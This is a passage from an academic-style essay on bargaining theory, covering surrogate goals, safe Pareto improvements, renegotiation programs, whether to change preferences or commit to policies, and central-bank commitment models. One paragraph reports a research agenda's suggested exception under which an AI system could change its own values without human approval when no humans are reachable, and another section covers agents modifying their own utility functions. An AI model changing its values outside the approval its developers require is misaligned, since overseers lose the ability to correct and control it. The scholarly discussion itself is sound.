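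Baumann remarks that an updateless agent would not need to modify itself. If the best policy for achieving U is to act like a maximiser of U + V when someone threatens the sphere, the agent will do that. Baumann thinks this may be a cleaner way to describe the idea, since it doesn't involve modifying utility functions.

In the worked example, an updateless Alice whose responses Bob could predict would rather take threats about spheres seriously than ignore them. But she would also consider refusing *every* demand, and she would lose nothing by doing so if it made Bob leave her alone. She would choose the surrogate policy only if she expected Bob to punish a blanket refusal, or to carry out his threats often enough to make refusing worse for her.

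## Safe Pareto improvements and when agents would accept them

Alice's surrogate goal protects her only if Bob goes along with it, and he has little reason to resist a change that leaves him no worse off. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how the parties play a game that leaves each of them at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as it had of winning the war, without the losses from fighting.

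### Comparing games without predicting them

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Daring is the better choice if the other driver swerves, but if both dare they crash. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, ask whether someone should let two friends play Chicken or have them play a trivial game in which each receives $5. The answer depends on how the friends would play Chicken, which has several equilibria. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the problem of predicting which equilibrium players will reach unsolved and probably unsolvable. They therefore make assumptions about how the outcome of one game relates to that of another, without predicting either.

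Let Π be the unknown rule that maps every game to the outcome the players would reach in it. A game G′ is an SPI on a game G if, for every Π that fits the assumptions, each player gets at least as much from Π(G′) as from Π(G), and for some such Π at least one player gets more. The players' original utility functions measure the payoffs in both games. Two assumptions restrict Π:

- Players ignore strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if some other action pays more whatever everyone else does. Deleting it does not change how the players act, and deleting such actions until none remain produces the "reduced game".
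- Players treat games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if their actions match one to one and each player's payoff v in one game corresponds to mv + b in the other. The multiplier m must be positive, and m and b may differ between players.

An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to treat isomorphic games differently, because multiplying all its payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which gamble it prefers. Real bargainers may still respond to the size of the stakes, so the second assumption is easier to doubt.

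### Chicken with Concede

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which Player 2 can also concede. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

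Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so the reduced game is ordinary Chicken. The players might try to avoid a crash by tossing a coin to decide who dares, which is worth 3 to each. But a player who expects to win 5 will refuse, and both players may expect to win 5, or say they do to get a better deal.

The players can instead agree to play a "token game". Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The words have no effect of their own, but the players have committed to act in the real game according to the result. They can also commit to payments.

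| Words on the papers | What the players then do | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 "dare", Player 2 "swerve" | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 "swerve", Player 2 "dare" | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

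Each payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, so the token game is isomorphic to Chicken. By the second assumption, the players will write down whatever they would have done in the original game. In every row, at least one player gains and neither loses. The gain comes from conceding, which Player 2 would never do without being paid. Conceding produces a total payoff of 8, while the best total in ordinary Chicken is 6.

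The token game keeps the 5/12 chance of a crash because it keeps the balance between daring and swerving the same. If a player thinks the other will dare with probability q, then in the original game daring is worth 5 − 14q and swerving 3 − 2q, so daring is better only if q is below 1/6. In the token game, the values are 5 − 7q and 4 − q, and the threshold is again 1/6. If the players had only softened the crash to −2, daring would have been better whenever q was below 2/5, and they would have had reason to dare more often. The token game avoids this by making swerving more attractive as well as making a crash less harmful.

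Token games can also work without payments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives an example in which two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. If one sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. The countries commit to a lottery over more ambitious claims, which neither would make alone because doing so would provoke international outrage. When both make such claims, one can get 8 while the other loses 1. The lottery gives the country that would have received 5 a two-thirds chance of 8 and a one-third chance of −1, so it still expects 5, while the other country expects 2 instead of 0.

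### Reaching the same kind of improvement with altered utilities

A token game is a form of policy commitment, because the players keep their utility functions and bind themselves to act on the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original SPI framework relies on changing delegates' preferences. By default, each player gives a delegate their own true utility function. The players can instead agree to restrict the delegates' actions and give them different utility functions, so that the delegates face a copy of the reduced game. The delegates play the copy as they would have played the original, but they reach outcomes that are better by the players' own values.

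Without payments, altering the delegates' utilities cannot improve Chicken with Concede. If Player 1 would have won 5 and left Player 2 with 1, the only outcomes that give Player 1 more leave Player 2 with 0. With payments, the players can improve the game by forbidding Player 2's delegate to dare and having both delegates treat "concede" as if it were "dare". When Player 1's delegate dares and Player 2's concedes, the delegates regard the result as a crash worth −9 to each. The real payoffs are 8 and 0, and a payment of 4 from Player 1 leaves each player with 4. If Player 1's delegate swerves and Player 2's concedes, Player 1 pays 6, so the players get 2 and 6 instead of 1 and 5. The other two outcomes stay the same.

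By the players' original values, a crash now gives each of them 4, whereas the token game only raised the payoff to −2. Altered utilities can do this because the delegates still have as much reason to avoid the crash as before, even though the players no longer do. The disadvantage is that each side must be confident that the other's delegate has the agreed utility function. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that this requires considerable insight into how the delegate makes decisions. In a token game, anyone who watches the play can check whether the players kept their promises, so courts or concern for reputation could enforce them. Token games also don't require delegates.

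### How often an SPI exists

A token game cannot improve an outcome that is already Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available lottery over outcomes would help one player without hurting another. The payoffs of such an outcome must stay the same. For each player, every payoff v becomes mv + b with the same m and b, so if two different payoffs stay the same, all of them do. A two-player game therefore has no such SPI without payments if its reduced game contains two or more different Pareto-optimal pairs of payoffs. If it contains none, an SPI always exists. If it contains exactly one, the answer depends on where that pair lies in each player's range, because a payoff in the middle of the range cannot stay fixed while the payoffs on both sides of it rise.

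Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper extends these results to players with additional powers:

- If players can commit to destroying some of their own payoff, a few more games have SPIs. With two players, only one of them can gain in these additional games.
- If players can pay each other, an SPI exists whenever no outcome of the reduced game reaches the highest possible total payoff. If some outcomes do reach it, at least one player must receive the same payoff in all of them. That payoff must be the player's highest or lowest, and the player must have some other possible payoff that can rise.
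- If outsiders are willing to bet on the result, an SPI exists in almost every game. It fails to exist only when the total payoff is the same throughout the reduced game and no deleted outcome has a higher total.

The last result relies on a kind of reverse insurance. In Chicken without the option to concede, every outcome except a crash has a total of 6. The players could commit never to crash and to pay an outsider 24 if both write "dare", leaving each with −9, the same as in a crash. If each writes "dare" with probability 1/6, the contract's expected payout is 24/36, or two thirds. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5⅓ to 6. The improvement is safe because the players keep the sale price whatever they write, but the outsider loses that price unless both write "dare".

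To get a safe Pareto improvement by altering utilities, the players need a part of the original game that has as many actions for each player as the reduced game. Each outcome in that part must be at least as good for everyone as the corresponding outcome of the reduced game, and at least one must be better for someone. With payments, only the players' total payoff has to meet this test.

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average gain is the increase in the players' total payoff under the best SPI for each game, assuming all outcomes of the reduced game are equally likely.

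| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain | Only one player can gain | Both gain, same favourite SPI | Both gain, different favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Altered utilities | 6.4% | 0.042 | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Altered utilities with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
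| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

Token games with payments are by far the most widely applicable, but in most of the games where they work, only one player can gain, so the other has no reason to object or to make an effort. Altering utilities without payments helps in fewer games than agreeing on an outcome does, but when it helps, the players nearly always prefer the same version.

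These percentages are a poor guide to how often SPIs would be available in real disputes. A random payoff table seldom contains a harmless copy of its own conflicts, but Alice can search for something like the platinum sphere and add it to the game. This makes altered utilities more useful than the percentages suggest.

### Programs that renegotiate

The SPIs above all depend on assumptions about how people play related games. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid those assumptions by letting each player submit a computer program that can read the other's code before it acts. A renegotiation program contains the program the player would otherwise have submitted, called the default, and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. When it meets another renegotiation program, it follows three steps:

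1. It works out what would happen if both players used their defaults.
2. It checks whether both players' rules replace that outcome with the same improvement.
3. If they do, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise, it acts as the default would have acted.

The program runs its default against any other kind of program. The programs determine all of this before anyone acts, so this differs from two parties deciding to drop a commitment they have already made.

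DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two people whose AI assistants must choose a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0. Each person might tell their assistant to insist on their favourite slot, expecting the other assistant to give way. If both insist, renegotiation programs that move every clash to the third slot give each person 1 instead of 0. If one assistant would have given way, the insistent person still gets 3.

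Replacing the defaults with these renegotiation programs is an SPI whatever the defaults are. Players will also be willing to make the replacement if they are certain that others won't punish it. This means that when two programs don't renegotiate with each other, each must treat a renegotiation program as it would have treated that program's default. DiGiovanni and colleagues think it would be odd to punish a program for an offer that didn't change how it treated the other player.

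### Whether the players would bargain as before

In 2021, Vojtech Kovarik objected that an SPI may change the behaviour it is supposed to leave unchanged. If people know that a conflict will do less damage, they have reason to send tougher negotiators.

The altered-utility version of Chicken shows the problem. Judged by the players' original values, if Player 2's delegate dares, Player 1 now gets 4 from a delegate that dares and 2 from one that swerves. If Player 2's delegate swerves, Player 1 gets 5 from a delegate that dares and 3 from one that swerves. Player 1 therefore wants a delegate that always dares, and so does Player 2. If both find one, they get 4 each. The improvement is then no longer safe, because a player who would have won 5 in the original game is worse off.

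Alice and Bob have a similar problem. Suppose Alice can send either a soft negotiator, who concedes to 70 percent of threats, or a tough one, who concedes to 30 percent. She still loses 5 if her negotiator concedes and 20 if a threat against her life is carried out, and Bob's gains and losses are unchanged.

| | Alice's expected loss by her original values | Bob's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Soft negotiator, threat to her life | 9.5 | 2.9 |
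| Tough negotiator, threat to her life | 15.5 | 0.1 |
| Soft negotiator, threat to make the sphere | 3.5 | 2.93 |
| Tough negotiator, threat to make the sphere | 1.5 | 0.17 |

If Bob can threaten only her life, Alice sends the soft negotiator. Once she expects him to threaten the sphere, she prefers the tough one. Bob can foresee this, so he may refuse to deal with spheres at all. The worst result is that Bob threatens Alice's life after she has already chosen the tough negotiator. Her expected loss is then 15.5, more than if nobody had thought of surrogate goals.

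This change can happen without anyone planning it. Kovarik pointed out that if people keep the negotiators who get the best results, tougher negotiators will become more common once toughness has little downside. Oesterheld has accepted part of the objection. In a remark quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, he says it would be a problem if someone who planned to hand their affairs to an AI in 20 years trained their systems differently in the meantime because they expected surrogate goals to protect them.

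Players have less reason to change their behaviour in a token game because their own payoffs keep the same structure. In Chicken with Concede, each player still gains by daring only if the other's probability of daring is below 1/6. But a milder crash could affect choices made outside the game, such as whether to enter a dispute.

### Two kinds of independence

A party asked to join an SPI will want some assurance that joining won't lead the other side to demand more. The agenda proposes two ways to make this precise, both of which are still provisional:

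- *Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- *Foreknowledge independence* means that it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before deciding on them, that its counterpart would not take part.

Suppose an agent demands 60 percent of some resource from everyone because it expects most counterparts to use an SPI. It would have demanded only 50 percent from a counterpart it knew would not use one. Its demand does not depend on what the counterpart actually does, so it satisfies participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence because its demand depends on what it expects the counterpart to do. If it meets someone who demands 50 percent and has no SPI, their demands add up to 110 percent and they end up in a real conflict. With foreknowledge independence,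 both would have demanded 50 percent and avoided the conflict.

Renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence when players submit them at the same time, because neither player's choice can respond to the other's and each program keeps its default demands. Participation independence and suitable beliefs about punishment are together enough to make players willing to take part. The argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less settled. The clearest advantage of requiring it is that introducing an SPI could not worsen conflicts with those who refuse to use one.

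The order of an agent's decisions could therefore matter a great deal. If Alice chooses a negotiator first, knowing that she will adopt the surrogate goal later, she compares a loss of 3.5 from the soft negotiator with 1.5 from the tough one and sends the tough one. If she adopts the surrogate goal first, she already dreads the sphere as much as death when she chooses. She then compares a loss of 9.5 from the soft negotiator with 15.5 from the tough one and sends the soft one, as she would have without a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives this as a reason why a surrogate goal may have to come before any other bargaining commitment.

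This is a point in favour of preference change, because an agent whose new goal guides all its later decisions doesn't need a separate rule against exploiting its own protection. An agent that relies on a policy needs one that covers its choice of negotiators, its training of successors and anything else that affects how hard it bargains. The agenda raises the possibility that counterparts could verify the change of goal without establishing how the agent would have bargained otherwise. Whether that would be enough is an open question.

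Acting early is difficult if rivals are also hurrying to commit, and well-meant rules can hinder it. The agenda gives a hypothetical example in which developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans.

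### Better than the default, but not necessarily best

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes everyone better off than they would have been under some default way of playing. But an agent shouldn't necessarily choose the SPI, since it might prefer another strategy to both the SPI and the default. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs.

A safe Pareto improvement guarantees that everyone does at least as well under f(p) as under p, where p is a combination of strategies and f is the change. It does not guarantee that f(p) is at least as good as some other combination, p′, so an agent might reject the change if it expects to do better under p′. For example, if Alice could credibly refuse every demand and Bob then left her alone, she would do better than with a surrogate goal. In Chicken, a player who could make an unbreakable commitment to dare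 might expect to win 5 every time and see no reason to accept a token game in which a swerving opponent keeps 3.

One response is to find an SPI that works for every possible default, as renegotiation programs aim to do. A player who wants to commit to daring can make that commitment the default and add renegotiation to it. If the other player has done the same, they can still avoid the crash. Another response, which Oesterheld calls "decision factorization", is for the agent to adopt the surrogate goal first and only then decide whether to make other commitments, such as refusing all demands. The surrogate goal no longer competes with those commitments, because it can be combined with any of them.

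Neither response fully explains why an agent would accept the SPI in advance. Alice might still worry that Bob would treat her more harshly if she had a surrogate goal, even if the goal would leave her better off whenever he treated her the same. The agenda treats this as a separate question, and the answer depends on what agents believe about those who opt out.

### Agreeing on which improvement to use

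Players may also want different SPIs. When a payment replaces the crash in Chicken with a total of 8, each player would like to keep most of it. If they insist on different divisions, they are back in the original game and may crash. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept in place of a failed bargain, and the set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a rule both players have adopted picks an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other. Under certain assumptions, each player can then expect at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one with no possible Pareto improvement. That payoff is 1 for each person in the meeting example and 1 instead of −9 in ordinary Chicken,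 which is about as good for each player as giving in completely.

Players can safely accept this minimum because it does not reward stubbornness. A driver who dares against another daring driver gets 1, the same as from swerving. If the fallback were worth 2, daring would do better than swerving, and each driver would have reason to provoke a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their approach cannot guarantee more than this minimum, since players with sufficiently optimistic beliefs may hold out for more and fail to agree on anything better.

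But the minimum removes the penalty for being stubborn, even though it doesn't reward it. A driver who is sure of getting 1 after a clash loses nothing by daring. The proof rules out this problem by assuming players are certain that nobody will bargain harder in response to a more generous offer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda concedes that the published algorithm makes its fallback offer unconditionally and so "invites exploitation". The proposed fix is to withdraw the offer from anyone who bargains harder because of it. That requires each program to verify what the other would have done if nobody had offered a fallback. The fix also may not work if agents set their demands using only crude information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all.

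## Whether a changed preference and a policy can produce the same behaviour

Changing one's preferences in order to do better by the old ones can seem unnecessary, a puzzle that Miller and colleagues raised against their own defence of preference change. Suppose an agent with utility function U is considering a switch to U′, and let B and B′ be the behaviours that are best by U and U′ respectively. The switch makes sense only if B′ scores higher than B by U. But then B was not the best behaviour by U after all, and the agent could adopt B′ and keep U.

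They answer that B′ may include changing U. They imagine a villain who holds a gun to the agent's head and has a neuroscanner that reads utility functions. Unless the agent adopts the utility function the villain wants, the villain will shoot the agent and destroy everything to which U assigns high value. The best behaviour according to U is then to give up U, and an agent that keeps U cannot behave this way.

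### How far the answer reaches

The villain cares about the utility function itself, but most people who deal with the agent care about what it will do. In the promise game, Alice cares about the machine's penalty for breaking its word only as evidence that she will get her reward. She would be persuaded just as well if the machine had handed the reward to a reliable third party. In such cases the agent would do as well with B′ and its old utility function, provided it can keep to B′ and others can tell it will.

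Another answer to the riddle is that keeping to B′ may be the difficult part. A machine that decides afresh at every step will break its promise once Alice has played Nice. To follow B′, it needs an outside device, a way of deciding that does not reopen the question, or a new utility function. Changing U is therefore one of several ways to get the right behaviour here, but it is the only thing that would satisfy the villain.

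Another of Miller and colleagues' examples is closer to the villain's case. A paperclip maximiser expects to meet hostile agents, so it visibly changes itself to suffer enormous harm whenever anyone makes a green paperclip. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its old goal of having as many paperclips as possible. If the machine merely acted as though it minded, the plan would work only while its enemies were fooled.

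The world might also respond to how an agent makes decisions. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a hypothetical person who gives bad options to agents that use functional decision theory and excellent ones to agents that use causal decision theory, which compares what each act would cause. An engineer who expected this would change the agent's values rather than its decision procedure.

The essay recommends such a change of preference for blackmail. A victim with enough pride would rather bring the blackmailer down than pay, so blackmailers have little reason to try. A victim who refuses because of functional decision theory gets the same protection. But when a predictor offers them the two transparent boxes, the functional decision theorist takes one and the proud agent takes both, because pride gives it no reason to leave $1,000 behind. The proud agent would take only one if it also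 had a taste for doing so worth more than $1,000. So a suitable preference exists for each problem, but the agent may have to be given a new one each time.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when nobody reacts to such changes. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use next. They compared three ways of valuing the future:

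- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It gives itself a function that awards full marks to everything and loses interest in its task.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present function but fails to foresee that a modified self would act differently. It is indifferent to modifying itself and may do itself damage by accident.
- A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present function and foresees how its modified self would act. It makes only changes that cost nothing by its present function.

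*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues strengthened its result by showing that a realistic agent's changes stay harmless even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. But they assumed that what the agent observes cannot depend on how it has modified itself. This rules out an attacker who stays away because the defender has acquired a taste for retaliation or installed a new policy. Under that assumption, which Miller and colleagues drop, the riddle is sound and neither remedy makes a difference.

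### A utility function for every policy

If others respond only to conduct, the remaining question is whether each route can produce all the conduct that the other can. It is easy to show that a policy can produce any behaviour that a changed preference can, since an agent could adopt as its policy whatever pattern of behaviour the changed preference would lead to.

For the other direction, Everitt and colleagues take any policy and define a utility function from it:

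u(history) = 1 if the latest action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

If an agent's utility function gives 1 for each step that follows a policy and less for any step that departs from it, following the policy is optimal for that agent. They conclude that changing the utility function can achieve any change of policy. For a defender committed to retaliation, the function gives 1 for retaliating after an attack and 0 for yielding.

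The construction works because utility can depend on the whole history. Suppose Gauthier's retiring farmer helps a neighbour who has already helped with the farmer's own harvest, but would not help one who had done nothing. In both cases the farmer chooses between some days of work and none, with the same consequences from then on, so no ranking of those consequences alone could lead the farmer to work in one case and rest in the other. A ranking that also counts the neighbour's earlier help could, and people would call that preference gratitude. McClennen's resolute agents also let the past affect their choices, since they reject separability. Describing them as maximisers requires the same kind of backward-looking preference, such as a wish to keep one's word.

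Random policies are harder to copy by changing a preference. In the attack game, the attacker stays away if the chance of retaliation is above one half, so the defender could install a device that retaliates with a probability of 60 percent. If an attack came anyway, the defender's expected payoff would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3, compared with 1 under certain retaliation. With a 10 percent chance of an unpreventable attack, using the device instead of certain retaliation raises the defender's overall expected payoff from 9.1 to 9.3. A taste for retaliation can't produce this behaviour. The defender always retaliates if the taste is stronger than 5 and never does if it is weaker. At exactly 5 the defender is indifferent, and the attacker has no reason to expect 60 percent in particular. To copy the policy, the defender would have to acquire a preference for following the result of a random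 draw.

An observer cannot tell from an agent's behaviour whether it changed its preferences or committed to a policy, because every fixed policy has a utility function that would produce the same behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour fits an agent that ranks that history above all others. A defender that has just retaliated may have enjoyed it, hated the thought of yielding, kept a resolution or been unable to stop a machine that retaliates automatically. A longer record would not help, since even a complete list of what the defender would do in every situation has a matching utility function.

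To choose between these explanations, the observer has to either make a further assumption, such as that the agent's preferences are fairly simple, or look at how the agent reaches its decisions. A function copied from a policy is also of little use to the agent, because it contains only what was in the policy and so gives no guidance in cases the policy leaves out.

### What the defender wants besides retaliating

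A changed preference and a policy can produce different behaviour when the agent faces choices that the policy does not cover. Each defender below would retaliate after an attack, and each deters an attacker who knows this. The last column gives the most that each would sacrifice, according to its own utility function, to prevent an otherwise certain attack.

| Defender | Peace | Attack, then yielding | Attack, then retaliation | Would sacrifice |
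|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values, bound by a device | 10 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| A taste for retaliation worth 6 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| A distaste for yielding worth 6 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| The function copied from the policy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an alarm system costing 0.5 would remove the remaining 10 percent chance of an attack. The bound defender values it at 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and buys it. The defender with a taste for retaliation values it at 0.3 and doesn't buy it, a net loss of 0.4 by the original values. The defender with the copied function places no value on the alarm, because it gets the maximum score in both peace and war as long as it follows the rule.

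The defender with a distaste for yielding buys the alarm, just as the bound defender does. Its changed preference lowers the value of yielding, which it will now never do, so it still ranks peace and retaliation as before. The taste for retaliation raises the value of something that will sometimes happen, which distorts the defender's other choices. An agent can therefore change its preferences without altering what it tries to bring about, but only if it chooses the change carefully.

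These defenders would also respond differently to being released from the commitment. If someone offered to disconnect the device after an attack, the bound defender would accept and get 6 instead of 1. Neither defender with changed preferences would have any use for the offer, since both already want to retaliate.

They also respond differently to surprises. Suppose both sides learn, before any attack, that retaliation would leave the defender with −90 instead of 1. The device still retaliates. A taste or distaste worth 6 is now far too weak to keep the defender from yielding, so the attacker attacks. An updateless defender reconsiders which policy is best by its original values and keeps the threat only if an unpreventable attack is unlikely enough. The table gives expected payoffs by the original values.

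| Defender | 10% chance of an unpreventable attack | 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Device that always retaliates | 0 | 8 |
| Taste or distaste worth 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Updateless | 6 | 8 |

When the chance is 10 percent, the changed preference gives the better result because it does not hold the defender to the threat. When the chance is 2 percent, the threat is still worth making, but the preference is too weak to support it. The updateless defender does well in both cases, but only if the attacker can follow its reasoning. A longer policy that specified what to do at each cost of retaliation would do equally well, but someone would have to think to write it beforehand.

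### Whether an updateless agent has changed its preferences

An updateless agent may pay Omega in counterfactual mugging because it still cares about the world where the coin landed heads. This looks like a change of preferences, since most people would stop caring about that world once they saw the coin land tails.

The LessWrong post *udt agents as deontologists* describes a spectrum of ways to understand such an agent. At one end, the agent still cares about every world its builders thought possible when they wrote its code, in proportion to how probable they thought each one was. At the other end, it cares only about whether its act in the actual world maximises a fixed formula that its builders gave it. The agent then resembles a deontologist, who judges acts by whether they are right rather than by their results.

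In the version of the theory that the post considers, the agent maximises

pr(P₁) × u₁(E₁) + pr(P₂) × u₂(E₂) + …,

where each P is a possible world, E is the way that world unfolds, pr is its original probability and u its value. With Omega's fair coin, pr is 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, and only the products of pr and u affect the choice. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the 0.5 on heads is a probability that the agent declines to revise or a measure of how much it cares about a world that never came about. The first reading makes the payment a policy commitment and the second makes it an unusual preference, but the arithmetic is the same.

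On the deontological reading, the agent gets all its utility from doing the right thing, and paying is the right thing. This has a strange consequence in the "true" counterfactual mugging that the post imagines, where Omega asks for utility instead of money. The agent can't comply, because giving up utility would be the right thing and so would give it utility. A commenter objected that anyone could interpret any agent in this way. That objection seems correct. Saying that the agent wants only to do what its formula selects is like deriving a utility function from a policy, and it gives no reason to think that the agent's other wants have changed.

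The agent's responses to the alarm and the offer of release are more informative. An updateless defender still puts peace 9 points above retaliation, so it buys the alarm, as the bound defender does. But if someone offers to release it from its policy after an attack, it refuses, because a policy of accepting such offers would have encouraged the attack. In refusing, it behaves like a defender that has come to prefer retaliation, but it has kept its original ranking of outcomes and only stopped acting on that ranking one step at a time.

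Learning to decide in this way would be a considerable change for a person who began by caring only about what actually happens. Whether it is a change of preference depends on whether "preference" means a ranking of outcomes or whatever determines the person's choices. McClennen uses the second meaning when he remarks that a resolute agent prefers the *action* of keeping to its plan.

### A central bank with several remedies

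Monetary policy offers a case where several preferences and several policies compete to do the same job, and a small model shows how well each does it. Society's loss is

inflation² + w × (output − k)².

Output is measured from its natural level, k is how far above that level society would like output to be, and w is the weight on output relative to inflation. Output depends on surprise inflation and on a random shock s:

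output = inflation − expected inflation + s.

The public forms its expectations first. The bank then sees the shock and sets inflation. Let w and k both be 1, and let the shock have mean 0 and variance 4.

A bank with no commitment takes expected inflation as given and minimises the loss by setting inflation at (expected inflation + 1 − s)/2. The public foresees this, and its expectation is correct on average only if it expects inflation of 1. Inflation is then 1 − s/2 and output is s/2. The two parts of the loss average 2 each, so the total is 4. Society has average inflation of 1 but gets no extra output on average.

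A rule of zero inflation removes that burden, but output then absorbs every shock in full. The expected loss is the average of (s − 1)², which is 4 + 1 = 5, so the rule is worse than no commitment. With these values of w and k, the rule would be better only if the variance of the shock were below 2.

The best rule sets inflation at −s/2, so that it absorbs half of each shock and averages zero. Inflation then contributes 1 to the expected loss and output contributes 2, for a total of 3. The bank would be tempted to break this rule too, because if the public expected zero inflation, the bank would prefer to set inflation half a point higher than the rule allows.

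Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, analysed the inflation-averse banker, who in this model puts a weight v on output that is smaller than society's weight of 1. Average inflation falls to v, and society's expected loss is

1 + v² + 4(1 + v²)/(1 + v)².

The loss is smallest, at about 3.47, when v is about 0.53. This is lower than the loss without commitment but higher than the best rule's loss of 3. The banker keeps average inflation down to 0.53, but lets about 65 percent of each shock through to output when 50 percent would be best. A banker with v = 0 would follow the rule of zero inflation, with its loss of 5. Rogoff also concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, because a banker who cared only about inflation would make employment too variable when supply shocks are large.

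In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, Walsh (1995) avoids this drawback by giving a banker who shares society's preferences a contract that ties rewards to actual inflation. Here the right contract imposes a penalty of 2 × inflation. The banker then sets inflation at (expected inflation − s)/2, the public expects zero, and inflation is −s/2. The expected loss is 3, the same as under the best rule. Because the penalty rises by the same amount with each extra point of inflation, it removes the temptation to inflate without changing how the banker responds to shocks. Walsh showed that the best contract works even if the bank has private information.

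The contract is an outside incentive, like the house buyer's bet. But a banker could have a preference that does exactly the same thing. Suppose the banker thinks the ideal rate of inflation is −1, while society's ideal is zero. Then the banker's dislike of inflation is

(inflation + 1)² = inflation² + 2 × inflation + 1.

Apart from the constant 1, which affects no decision, this is society's own dislike of inflation plus Walsh's penalty, so the two bankers will behave identically whatever happens. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that a suitably lowered inflation target can reproduce the best linear contract and improve on Rogoff's banker. A banker who shared society's views on inflation but did not want to push output above its natural level would also reach 3.

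Contracts and targets match less exactly under other assumptions. Svensson found that if unemployment persists from one period to the next, the best target still removes the excess average inflation but leaves inflation more variable than it should be, while the best contract avoids both problems. Giving that target to a banker of Rogoff's type corrects the excess variability. A Bank of England working paper, *Incentive Schemes for Central Bankers under Uncertainty*, found that the contract also does better when nobody is sure of the banker's preferences, because the uncertainty makes inflation more variable under a target.

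The simple contract relies on a banker who shares society's preferences. *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* notes that a banker who does not would need more complicated incentives. In the model, a penalty could bring average inflation to zero under a banker who gives output a weight of 0.5, but that banker would still respond too little to shocks, and the loss would be 3.22.

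### When society wants something new

Now let k rise to 2, so that society wants output further above its natural level. The public knows this before it forms its expectations, but nobody adjusts the bank's arrangements. The temptation to inflate is twice as strong, but Walsh's penalty offsets only the old temptation, so average inflation rises from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Inflation | Expected loss, k = 1 | Expected loss, k = 2 |
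|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | k − s/2 | 4 | 10 |
| Zero inflation | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Rogoff's banker, v = 0.53 | 0.53k − 0.35s | 3.47 | 7.31 |
| Walsh's penalty of 2 × inflation | k − 1 − s/2 | 3 | 7 |
| Banker who aims at natural output | −s/2 | 3 | 6 |
| Best shock-dependent rule | −s/2 | 3 | 6 |

Society's loss under the contract is now 7, compared with 6 under the best policy and 10 without commitment. The banker who wants inflation of −1 has the same incentives as the contract creates, and so does no better. A penalty of 4 × inflation would bring the loss back to 6, but letting the parties revise the contract raises the problem of renegotiation. The banker who aims at natural output needs no revision, because k does not affect that banker's decisions.

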